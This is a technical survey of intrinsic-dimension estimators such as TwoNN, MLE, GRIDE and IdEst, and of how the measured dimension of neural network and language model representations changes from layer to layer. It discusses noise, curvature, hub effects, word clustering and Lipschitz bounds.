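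Discarding most of the points also lets TwoNN estimate dimension at a larger scale, because the remaining neighbours are farther apart. Osman and colleagues note that this reduces statistical power, a loss GRIDE avoids by keeping every point.

### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

The estimate can change a great deal with k. For example, a dataset might consist of 10,000 points placed at random on a ring of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added in each of ten directions perpendicular to the ring's plane. Neighbouring points on the ring are on average 0.0006 apart, but the noise separates two points by about 0.045, some 70 times as much. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly those with similar noise, so an estimate at k = 2 reflects the noise directions and is several times the ring's true dimension of 1.

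At k = 1,000, the neighbours extend about 0.3 along the ring in each direction, so the noise adds little to their distances. A rough calculation with the GRIDE rule gives estimates of about 1.05 at k = 1,000, 1.03 at k = 2,000 and 1.13 at k = 5,000. When the neighbourhood covers the whole ring, the farthest neighbour is on the opposite side, at distance 2, and the median neighbour is a quarter-turn away, at distance √2. The ratio of these distances is √2, so the ring's curvature raises the estimate to 2.

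This is why researchers compute the estimate at many scales and look for a plateau, a range of k over which it hardly changes. Noise distorts the estimate at the smallest scales, and curvature distorts it at the largest. If the cloud looks roughly flat at some range of scales in between, the estimate should settle there. In the example, the plateau runs from about 1,000 to a few thousand neighbours, and TwoNN misses it. With less data there might be no plateau, because even the nearest neighbours could be far enough apart for the curvature to matter.

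Estimating intrinsic dimension requires choosing a scale, because a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension. Binnie and colleagues point out that a sufficiently twisted curve can always pass through all the points. The dimension belongs to the distribution that produced them, and estimating it means assuming that the underlying surface does not bend too sharply between samples.

Binnie and colleagues tested 13 methods on artificial data with known dimensions. Noise in every coordinate affected all the methods, especially when the surface had far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough to change some estimates significantly. A few outliers had little effect on most methods. They had tuned the settings on clean data, so GRIDE might have performed better at a larger scale.

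Curvature can make an estimate too high or too low. On curved two-dimensional surfaces, MLE slightly underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with both the curvature and k. Binnie and colleagues also compared a six-dimensional sphere with the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which is also six-dimensional. With 2,500 points on each, as k increased, the MLE estimate levelled off below six for the sphere and above six for the rotations.

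### Why high dimensions are hard to measure

The methods assume that a point's neighbours are close to it, but in high dimensions they rarely are. Among 10,000 random points in a square with sides of length 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away. Among the same number of points in a 20-dimensional cube with the same side length, it is typically more than 0.7 away, which is farther than the distance of 0.5 from the cube's centre to each face. Halving the distance between neighbours takes four times as many points in the square and about a million times as many in the cube.

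Edges cause a related error. A point near the edge of a cloud lacks neighbours on one side, so its neighbour count grows too slowly with distance and the estimate falls. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19 per cent of a disc's area but 88 per cent of a 20-dimensional ball's volume, so most points in the ball are near the edge.

In tests by Binnie and colleagues, most methods did well on low-dimensional data but struggled above about six dimensions, usually giving estimates that were too low. The usual explanation is sparse sampling, but they doubt that it explains everything. Accuracy improved only slowly as the sample grew from 625 to 5,000 points. The edge effect also varies with the shape of the surface, and estimates for sets of rotations, which have no edge, were often too high. A true dimension of 50 will therefore probably be underestimated, but we cannot assume this for an unfamiliar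 cloud of points.

Some methods try to correct for sample size. Ong and colleagues found that their estimator responds too weakly to changes in dimension when samples are small. They therefore calibrate it once on random Gaussian points of known dimension and reuse the result for any dataset of the same size. They consider this safe because the limit does not depend on the data's distribution. Binnie and colleagues are warier of such corrections in general, because the corrections work only if the new data resemble the calibration data and have the same bias.

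### Points that are spaced too evenly

Nearest-neighbour methods can also fail on a simple curve with no noise. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. MLE did not converge to 1, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points.

TwoNN overestimates the dimension of an evenly spaced line, which is 1. Each interior point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so μ = 1 and ln μ = 0. Only the two end points have neighbours at unequal distances, with μ = 2. For 200 points, TwoNN therefore gives 200/(2 ln 2), or about 144, and the estimate keeps rising with the number of points. MLE does better because it uses more distant neighbours. On the same line, away from the ends, the formula above gives 2.2 with k = 4 and 1.2 with k = 20.

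The problem in this example is that the sampling is too regular, although the example is sometimes taken to be about uneven sampling. The derivation of TwoNN assumes that the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, which is impossible when points are equally spaced. A proof by Ong and colleagues indicates that gradual changes in density are much less harmful. Representations may well be more regular than random points. Mordacq and colleagues point out that training image networks without labels creates dependencies between data points, which violates the assumption of independence.

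Their alternative, IdEst, uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In D dimensions, the total length of the tree grows roughly as n^((D−1)/D), where n is the number of points. Extra points hardly lengthen the tree on a line, but on a flat sheet its length grows as √n. The researcher measures the tree for samples of different sizes and plots the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of n. If the slope is m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m).

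IdEst gave the correct answer of 1 on the helix. Mordacq and colleagues also expect it, on theoretical grounds, to tolerate uneven density, but the helix does not test this. In high dimensions, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate, a weakness that Binnie and colleagues describe for estimators of this type. For example, a dimension of 20 corresponds to a slope of 0.95, but a measured slope of 0.96 gives an estimate of 25.

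Mordacq and colleagues applied IdEst to 33 pretrained image models. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to support more accurate linear probes, with a rank correlation of about −0.74 on ImageNet. RankMe, the effective-rank measure, correlated positively with accuracy, at 0.49. As they trained one network, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank rose, so its representations spread into more linear directions even though fewer coordinates were needed to describe them. IdEst had mixed results as a way of choosing training settings. For one training method, selecting by IdEst gave a network with 66.4 per cent accuracy, when the best available had 66.5. For another, it gave one with 65.5 per cent, while selecting by RankMe gave the best, at 69.1.

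### A hub of short vectors

A few misplaced points can inflate the dimension estimate for an entire cloud. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) studied the token-embedding tables of language models. Each token in the vocabulary has one row in the table, which is the vector that enters the network when that token appears.

In many tables, some rows are much shorter than the rest and so lie close to the origin. Two ordinary rows of length 1 are usually about 1.41 apart, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, but a very short row is only about 1 away from each of them. So an ordinary row's two nearest neighbours are often both short rows, at nearly the same distance. If those distances are 1.000 and 1.002, the log of their ratio, ln μ, is 0.002, which on its own corresponds to a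 dimension of 500. Quemy calls the short rows a hub, because the same few points are the nearest neighbours of thousands of others.

Kataiwa and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of the table grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open language models. Quemy reproduced their estimates, which rise from 27 for the 160-million-parameter model to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter model. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows, the estimates fell to between about 10 and 17 at every size. Removing a random tenth instead raised the original estimates slightly.

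The table shows MLE dimension estimates with k = 5 for some of the models Quemy tested. The last column uses every row, scaled to length 1, which also moves the hub away from the origin.

| Model | All rows | Without shortest tenth | All rows, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |
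| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |

Gemma-4 has no group of unusually short rows, and scaling does not change its estimate. In GLM-4.7, scaling backfires because 485 rows of almost zero length all point the same way. Scaling turns them into a tight cluster on the unit sphere, so nearby tokens again have neighbours at equal distances.

In Pythia-160M, putting back a random quarter of the removed rows was enough to raise the estimate from 10 to 26, almost its original value. Quemy also reran a test from Robinson and colleagues, who had measured a dimension for each token in GPT-2 and interpreted the very high values as a violation of the manifold hypothesis. Removing the short rows lowered the median dimension over 4,000 tokens from 507 to 41. The formal test rejected the hypothesis for 3 tokens before the removal and 2 after, so the hub explains the high estimates but not those few rejections.

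This is a preprint by one author, and the corrected values are less certain than the finding that the hub inflates the original ones. Quemy also split each table into small cells and measured them separately. On synthetic data, this method was accurate only up to about 15 dimensions and gave underestimates above that. The study covers only embedding tables, not the representations in later layers, but the geometry would be the same for any cloud with a few points near its centre. Repeating the estimate without the shortest vectors is an easy way to check for the effect.

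### Clusters of the same word

Even with a sound method and ordinary text, the estimate can depend on how often the dataset repeats a word. Osman and colleagues took 10,000 representations of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, and ran GRIDE with k = 128. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer. This looks like a result about grammar, and one could easily attribute it to nouns' greater variety of meaning.

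But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample only about 43. Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 words from each class and 400 samples of each word. The result reversed, and prepositions had the higher dimension.

To find out why, they varied the number of distinct words and kept everything else fixed. Each sample was four consecutive sentences from an English Wikipedia article, cut off at a chosen noun in the fourth so that the model read that noun last. They recorded the final token's representation at every layer. The eleven conditions had 10,000 samples each and ranged from one noun used 10,000 times, through steps such as 25 nouns used 400 times each, to 10,000 nouns used once each. The preceding sentences always differed, even when the noun was the same. They then ran GRIDE at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512.

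At every scale, the conditions formed two groups. Estimates were low for conditions with few distinct nouns, and adding nouns within this group lowered them further. Estimates were high for conditions with many distinct nouns, where adding more raised them until they levelled off. Usually one condition fell between the groups, starting near the low group in the early layers and joining the high group by the final layers.

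Osman and colleagues explain this by clustering: representations of one word in different contexts tend to be closer to each other than to representations of other words. Suppose each noun has m samples. If k is smaller than m, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares can belong to the same word as the starting point. In this range, which they call the local regime, the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with context. If k/2 is at least m, the word has too few samples to fill even the nearer neighbourhood, so both neighbours come from other words. In this range, which they call the global regime, the estimate describes how different words are arranged. Between these regimes, GRIDE compares a neighbour inside the cluster with one outside it.

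The change therefore begins at k = m. Since m is the number of samples divided by the number of distinct words, this happens at

distinct words = samples / k.

With 10,000 samples, that is 625 words at k = 16, 78 at k = 128 and about 20 at k = 512. The rule has no adjustable parameters. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided, rising between 1 and 2 as predicted. The change occurred at the same point when they replaced GRIDE with MLE or mixed in other parts of speech. It also held in seven other language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

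The rule accounts for the original comparison between nouns and prepositions. The 43 prepositions averaged about 230 samples each, well above k = 128, so GRIDE was mostly measuring how individual prepositions vary with context. The 2,600 nouns had only about four samples each, so it was measuring how nouns differ from one another. After matching, every word had 400 samples, so both estimates measured how individual words vary with context. The reversed result suggests that a typical preposition's representation varies along more dimensions across contexts than a typical noun's. It does not show which class as a whole occupies more dimensions.

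This also complicates the search for a plateau. On the noisy ring, only the larger-scale estimate was correct. With clustered words, the estimates at small and large k measure different things, and both may be valid. A plateau shows that the estimate is stable over a range of scales, but the researcher must still check which points are neighbours at those scales.

Any other feature that makes inputs cluster could have a similar effect. Osman and colleagues suggest that text from a technical field might form a tighter cluster than general text, which would affect a comparison between the two. Published comparisons sometimes conflict. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) used TwoNN and found a higher intrinsic dimension when a model learned a task from examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on the task. They cite a concurrent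 study by Doimo and colleagues that found the opposite. Differences in clustering are one possible explanation.

The clustering assumption holds less well in the later layers. Osman and colleagues measured what share of a representation's m − 1 nearest neighbours came from the same word. The share was close to 100 per cent in the early and middle layers, but by the final layers it fell to between 20 and 40 per cent in the most diverse conditions, still far above chance. As the clusters loosen, a condition near the boundary can move from the local regime to the global one partway through the network. Its estimated dimension then shows a sharp extra peak in the late layers, which is easy to mistake for a property of the model.

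## How does measured dimension change from layer to layer?

A layer profile plots the estimated dimension at each layer in order of depth. It usually rises in the early or middle layers and then falls. The height and position of the peak vary between models, and some measures give a dip where others give a peak. Schulte and Rügamer have asked whether these curves show a real change in dimension.

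### Images and proteins

The best-known early profiles came from convolutional networks, which classify images by combining information from neighbouring pixels. Ansuini and colleagues reported in 2019 that intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers and fell towards the output, a shape now often called a hunchback. The final values ranged from 13 to 24, and networks with lower final values tended to be more accurate. The fall makes sense because a classifier can discard differences in lighting or position that don't affect the class.

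A transformer that predicts missing or upcoming tokens has to recover details of its input, so its last layers can't freely discard them. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of such models: ESM-2, which fills in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT), which predicts the next pixel of an image. They averaged each input's token vectors, so each protein or image gave one point per layer, and ran TwoNN on about 25,000 proteins and 90,000 images.

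In ESM-2, the peak took up roughly the first third of the network. It reached about 20 in a model with 35 million parameters, 25 at 650 million and 32 at 3 billion. The dimension then fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose near the end to about its value at the input. This low dimension was similar at every model size, although the width ranged from 480 to 2,560. Valeriani and colleagues compare it with an earlier estimate of 6 to 12, which came from comparing protein sequences directly. They take the match as a sign that these layers capture how proteins vary through evolution, though the two ranges overlap only between 6 and 7.

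The fall was much smaller in iGPT. Measured dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large models, and fell only to about 22 in all three, around 40 per cent of the way through the network. The two larger models then rose to a second, lower peak. The value of 22 lies within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found at the output of image classifiers, even though iGPT was trained without class labels.

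Valeriani and colleagues also measured how many of each point's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. About half did in the first 40 per cent of ESM-2's layers, compared with more than 90 per cent in the larger models' layers where dimension is low. The peak in dimension therefore coincides with a large change in which points are neighbours, and the layers after it change little.

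In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the early peak in dimension formed before the valley in the middle layers. Saved copies of the model show that the peak had appeared by 10,000 of 500,000 training steps, when the dimension in the later layers was still close to that of an untrained network. Most of the drop in the middle layers came between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The large iGPT model began with a flat profile and also developed its first peak before its valley.

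### Language models with about 7 billion parameters

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied language much more fully. They used OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which come from different families but all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a broad mixture of sources). They kept only the last token's representation, so each point stands for one sequence, and the dimension of the point cloud reflects how sequences differ from one another.

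They estimated the dimension with GRIDE on groups of 10,000 sequences. For each model and text collection, they chose a scale at which the estimate levelled off. This usually meant comparing the distances to roughly the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling the scale hardly changed the values or the shape of the curve.

All five models had a clear peak in measured dimension. In four of them it began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues report estimates on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the width. All five also had a second peak near the end, usually lower than the first, although in OLMo it was just as high. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in OPT and Pythia, the two models checked.

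Two controls suggest that the main peak depends on both what the network has learned and whether the text is meaningful. In the first, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each text collection before cutting it into sequences, which kept the frequency of every token but destroyed grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low at every layer. In the second, they measured Pythia at several points during training. The profile started low and became higher and more sharply peaked as training went on.

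### What changes at the peak

To find out what the high-dimensional layers do, Cheng and colleagues first compared each point's neighbours at different layers, using a measure called information imbalance. To compute it from layer A to layer B, they took each point's nearest neighbour in A and found that neighbour's rank by distance from the point in B. They then averaged the ranks over all N points and multiplied by 2/N. The score is near 0 if neighbours in A are also close in B, and near 1 if closeness in A is unrelated to closeness in B. With 10,000 points, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 0.1.

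Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the peak layers had stopped grouping sequences by their initial representations. Different models also grouped sequences in similar ways at their peaks, despite being trained separately. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in other models better than those models predicted neighbours in Pythia and OPT.

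Probes then tested what the representations contained. Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks, each with one layer of 200 units, on five tasks:

- **Sentence length:** estimate the number of tokens in the sentence.
- **Word content:** identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contains.
- **Bigram shift:** detect whether someone has swapped two adjacent words.
- **Odd man out:** detect whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original.
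- **Coordination inversion:** detect whether someone has reversed the order of two clauses.

Accuracy on the first two tasks, which concern the surface of the text, fell during the peak, although accuracy on word content recovered somewhat afterwards. Accuracy on the other three, which need grammar or meaning, generally reached its maximum during the peak and then stayed roughly constant. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the probes were not just memorising their examples.

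The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak in dimension and remained high.

Many properties of a network change around the middle, so some could coincide with the peak in dimension by accident. OPT helps test this because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models. Its probe accuracy also levelled off later, and its information about sentence length started to decline only when the peak began. This makes a coincidence less likely, but the evidence is still correlational. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing layers, or limiting their dimension during training, to test whether the high dimension itself matters.

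### Does meaning appear at the peak or in the valley?

Valeriani and colleagues, by contrast, found that the most meaningful representations came after the first peak, where the dimension was low. "Meaning" referred to the object's class for images and to remote homology for proteins, which is a shared evolutionary origin between proteins whose sequences have become very different. They therefore recommended using the layer at the minimum of the profile for practical tasks, since it can be found without labels.

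Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that differences in method may explain part of it. They used the last token of each input, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens. The two teams also tested for meaning differently. Cheng and colleagues trained probes, which can learn to use only a few relevant directions. Valeriani and colleagues counted how many of a point's nearest neighbours shared its label, and which points are nearest depends on every direction.

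These tests can give different results on the same cloud. Suppose 10,000 points have a label of +0.5 or −0.5 along one coordinate and vary independently along 30 others, each with variance 1. A linear probe can read the label perfectly. But the squared distance between two points averages about 60, and a difference in label adds only 1 to it. By a rough calculation, about 12 of a typical point's 30 nearest neighbours have the opposite label, compared with 15 by chance.

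Removing 25 of the other coordinates lowers the intrinsic dimension from 30 to 5 and greatly improves the neighbour test, so that nearly all of the 30 nearest neighbours have the right label. The probe is perfect before and after the removal. A network could therefore make meaning readable at the peak in dimension and then discard unrelated variation in the valley. Both sets of results would then be correct, because they would describe different stages.

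Probe accuracy stayed high after the peak instead of dropping in the valley, which is consistent with this account. But neither study ran both tests on the same representations, and the models differed. A network that processes proteins or images may organise its layers differently from one that processes text. Repeating the neighbour test on the language models' last-token representations would help separate these explanations.

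### Do larger models have higher peaks?

In both ESM-2 and iGPT, the peak dimension grew with model size. Cheng and colleagues found the same in Pythia when they added versions with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters. It rose much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion than from 6.9 to 12 billion, and the increase wasn't proportional to the width, which rose from 2,560 to 4,096 to 5,120.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that peak dimension barely grew with model size among smaller models. He compared two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. TwoNN gave a peak of about 19 to 22 in all six, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the last one. Mabrok calls this shape an hourglass, which is misleading because an hourglass is narrowest in the middle.

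The values for the six models are not directly comparable with those from Cheng and colleagues. Mabrok used every token position in passages from Wikipedia, so some points came from the same passage and others from different ones. Each layer had only about 1,800 points, and small samples tend to produce underestimates when the dimension is high. Underestimation could have hidden part of any increase in peak dimension with model size. Repeated words could also have affected the estimates, as they did in the comparison of nouns and prepositions.

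MLE gave slightly higher values than TwoNN from layer 1 onwards, but both methods showed the same overall pattern across layers. They disagreed sharply only at layer 0, the token embeddings, where MLE gave inflated values. The short vectors that Quemy found in embedding tables may be one cause, but Mabrok did not test for them.

### Why shuffling words has opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling raised it, although the two studies had four models in common.

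The difference is in what each point represents. Viswanathan and colleagues took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 documents from the Pile as prompts and measured a separate cloud for each prompt, with each token's representation as a point. The dimension of each cloud shows how the tokens within one text differ from each other, but does not directly measure how one text differs from another.

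In one experiment, researchers split each prompt into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks disrupted the text more, and at the most extreme level each block was a single token. Measured dimension peaked in the early to middle layers at every level of shuffling, and the peak was higher when the blocks were smaller. Three estimators gave the same pattern, including GRIDE, which was used to compare the distances from each token to its second and fourth nearest neighbours.

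Replacing words with random ones had a similar effect, even when the remaining words kept their order. In Llama, replacing 10 per cent of the words in Wikipedia texts was enough to raise the dimension measurably. The increase usually levelled off once about 40 to 60 per cent of the words had been replaced.

Viswanathan and colleagues also ran both kinds of measurement on Llama, using text from the same documents. They took a 20-token stretch from each of the 2,244 prompts and measured the cloud of last tokens, with and without shuffling. Shuffling lowered the peak for this cloud, as Cheng and colleagues had found, while shuffling a full prompt raised the peak within that prompt.

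Within a coherent prompt, the tokens share a subject and context, which limits how they can vary. Shuffling removes these constraints, so the tokens spread along more dimensions. Across prompts, the last token can reflect the subject, grammar and meaning of the whole sequence, and coherent sequences differ in all three. Shuffled sequences have little grammar or meaning for the network to extract, so fewer differences between them reach the last token.

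This explanation of the second effect follows Cheng and colleagues, who attribute the higher dimension of ordinary text to linguistic processing. Viswanathan and colleagues give a less consistent account. They say that the dimension across ordinary prompts is raised because the prompts share little meaning, but also that shuffling lowers it because shuffled prompts share even less.

### Entropy within a prompt

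*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also measured clouds of tokens within single prompts, but found that dimension dips in the middle layers instead of peaking. It used a linear measure, the entropy of the spectrum of a prompt's uncentred token representations. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank computed from eigenvalues, so a low entropy means that a few directions dominate the prompt's representations.

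The effective rank computed from singular values is always at least as large as the exponential of the entropy. Skean and colleagues state the reverse, but their mistake does not affect the layer profiles, which show the entropy itself.

On Wikipedia text, the per-prompt entropy of Pythia-410M fell sharply in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each position, and was fairly flat in Mamba, a language model without attention. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper dips. The dip also deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

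Within each transformer block, per-prompt entropy dropped most when the network added sublayer outputs back to the residual stream. Before this addition, the outputs of attention and the other sublayers showed only mild compression.

Skean and colleagues argue that training a model to predict tokens in order causes the dip. In a comparison of five image transformers, only the one trained to predict image patches in sequence had a mid-network dip. But Mamba also predicts the next token and has a much flatter curve, so architecture must matter too.

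The entropy dip in Pythia may be consistent with the peak in intrinsic dimension that Viswanathan and colleagues found within prompts, although the two seem to conflict. Entropy depends mostly on the largest directions, while nearest-neighbour estimates depend on small distances. If a layer adds the same large vector to every token, the uncentred entropy falls because one direction now dominates, but the distances between tokens don't change, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies used different models and prompt lengths and did not compare the measures directly.

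The table shows how the choice of points and measure affects the results.

| Study | What one point represents | Measure | Middle layers | Effect of scrambling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average of all tokens in one input | TwoNN | Low after an early peak | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of one sequence | GRIDE | High | Lower |
| Mabrok | Any token, from several passages | TwoNN | High | Not tested |
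| Viswanathan and colleagues | One token of a single prompt | GRIDE | High | Higher |
| Skean and colleagues | One token of a single prompt | Entropy of the spectrum | Low in Pythia | Higher, mainly in early layers |

The results in the last two rows are consistent for scrambled text but differ in the shape of the profile. Skean and colleagues replaced prompt tokens with random ones, which raised the per-prompt entropy of Pythia-410M, especially in the first few layers. Replacing tokens with repeats of others from the same prompt sharply lowered entropy in the middle layers.

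Skean and colleagues also tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the final layer by 2 to 16 per cent on average. Compression may help make representations useful, but strong compression within prompts can't be necessary for this advantage, because middle layers also beat the final layer in BERT and Mamba, which do not have Pythia's deep dip.

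They also define a per-dataset entropy, which treats each prompt's average token representation as one point. In BERT, this entropy was one of the two measures most strongly related to task performance across layers. The profiles with a mid-network dip were all computed within single prompts, so they don't show that different prompts become harder to tell apart in the middle layers. Chun and colleagues used one point per sentence and found that linear dimension rose and then fell across the layers of Llama 3.

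### Dimension and next-token uncertainty

Several of these studies relate dimension to surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower average surprisal means better predictions.

Cheng and colleagues compared 15 combinations of five models and three text collections. Combinations with a higher peak tended to have lower surprisal (better predictions), but the evidence was weak (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09). An earlier start to the peak was more strongly linked to good predictions (correlation of 0.65 between starting depth and surprisal, p = 0.01). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model which finishes analysing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction. However, each model appears three times in the comparison, so the 15 points are not independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

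Viswanathan and colleagues found a correlation of the opposite sign when they compared prompts within one model. Prompts with a higher dimension had higher surprisal in all four models, starting from the early layers. In OPT, the rank correlation was about 0.7. Both results can be correct because the comparisons differ. A better model may have a higher peak dimension across sequences, while within any one model, the tokens of a hard-to-predict text may spread along more dimensions.

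Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link within prompts by starting from the output. The model multiplies each final representation by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then turns the scores into probabilities. This multiplication nearly preserves differences in dimension between prompts, as the logarithms of the dimension before and after it have a correlation of 0.98. Prompts with higher-dimensional scores tended to have more uncertain predictions, with a correlation of 0.6 in Llama.

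They illustrate the second step with a simplified model. Suppose only K tokens can come next, and every possible way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. These distributions have K − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Their average entropy, measured in natural units, is

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K ≈ ln K − 0.42.

If next-token distributions were drawn uniformly at random, their average entropy would be about 1.9 nats with 10 possible tokens and about 4.2 with 100, so uncertainty would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Real predictions are not spread evenly over all possible distributions, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that the link between dimension and uncertainty still lacks a general proof. The link probably appears in early layers because a prompt's dimension there has a correlation above 0.6 with its dimension in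 the last layer.

They also used the whole profile to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. A linear classifier given only the estimated dimension at each layer of Llama reached 90 to 94 per cent accuracy on three datasets, while Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, scored between 53 and 80 per cent. However, for the dataset on which Llama Guard did best, the harmless examples came from the Pile and the attacks came from a separate collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish two kinds of writing. Accuracy also fell for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, to between 60 and 89 per cent across the datasets, as might be expected when each estimate uses so few points.

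## Does the rise and fall across layers show a real change in dimension?

In almost all published layer profiles, the estimated dimension rises across some layers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, and that the estimates therefore do not measure it. Their theorem is correct, but it concerns distances far smaller than the gaps between points in a real sample. At the distances found in a sample, a layer can raise or lower the dimension, and the profiles seem to reflect these changes.

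### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Let p(r) be the probability that a randomly chosen representation lies within distance r of a point x. On a D-dimensional surface, p(r) is roughly proportional to r^D when r is small. Strictly defined, the pointwise dimension at x is the limit of ln p(r)/ln r as r shrinks to zero. MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all estimate this limit, and their estimates would approach it with unlimited data.

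A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for every x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. Such a function can shrink distances by any amount, but it can stretch them by at most a factor of L.

A Lipschitz function sends every point within r/L of x to a point within r of f(x). If q(r) is the probability of landing within r of f(x), then q(r) is at least p(r/L), which is about (r/L)^D. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln r, which is negative for small r and so reverses the inequality, gives

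ln q(r)/ln r ≤ D − D ln L/ln r.

As r shrinks to zero, ln r goes to minus infinity and the last term vanishes, so the dimension after the layer is at most D, even if L is a million. But at any fixed r the last term remains, so L still matters.

Schulte and Rügamer give a matching proof for Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set instead of a single point. We cover the set with smaller and smaller pieces and add up their diameters, each raised to a power s. The Hausdorff dimension is the value of s above which we can make this total as small as we like. A Lipschitz function multiplies each piece's diameter by at most L, so it cannot raise this dimension either.

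The theorem implies that if every layer of a network is Lipschitz, the true dimension cannot rise with depth. The estimates do rise between some layers, so their error cannot affect all layers in a similar way. Researchers already knew that their estimates were too low in high dimensions, but their comparisons between layers depended on the error being similar across them.

The rise might also have come from mixing several kinds of input, each with its own surface. The theorem applies to each surface separately, so Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN on each of seven classes of ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-34 and other convolutional networks, the estimates for single classes still rose.

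### Do transformers meet the condition?

Most parts of a network are Lipschitz. In their appendix, Schulte and Rügamer list linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation layers.

Normalisation layers meet the condition because their implementations include a small constant. RMSNorm, for example, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, with the constant added under the square root. Without it, two tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions would end up far apart, however close they had been. A constant of 0.00001 ensures that the division stretches distances by a factor of at most 316, before the layer applies its learned weights.

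Standard self-attention is an exception. It has no single L that works for all inputs, but it has one on any bounded set of inputs, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such sets. Another exception is top-k gating, which some models use to send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Two almost identical representations can go to different sub-networks and end up far apart. This jump still can't raise the Hausdorff dimension if each sub-network is Lipschitz, because we can divide the inputs into finitely many groups by the sub-networks they use, and the dimension of a finite union is that of its highest-dimensional part.

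A more serious gap arises with language models. In a plain convolutional network, each layer's full output determines the next layer's. Language model profiles often use only the last token's representation, which each layer computes from the previous layer's representations of all the tokens so far. The theorem therefore limits its dimension by the dimension of the whole sequence's representation in the previous layer, not the last token's alone.

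For example, suppose every text has two tokens, and the first token's representation varies only along a coordinate a, and the last token's only along a coordinate b. The cloud of last tokens then has dimension 1. If attention copies a into an unused direction of the last token, the cloud in the next layer has dimension 2, even though every step is Lipschitz. The same problem affects profiles that average over tokens. Schulte and Rügamer describe how the last token depends on earlier ones, but still treat a rise in its estimated dimension as a violation of the theorem.

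### Text has dimension zero

Their other theoretical result also covers the last token. A model has a finite vocabulary, so we could list all possible prompts of finite length. A deterministic model turns each prompt into one point per layer and position, so we could list the possible representations too. If a point has probability c, any ball around it has probability at least c, however small its radius r. As r shrinks, the ratio ln c/ln r goes to zero, so the pointwise dimension is 0 at every layer. The Hausdorff dimension is also 0.

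By this standard, the true dimension of text representations does not change across layers, and estimates of 10 or 20 are too high.

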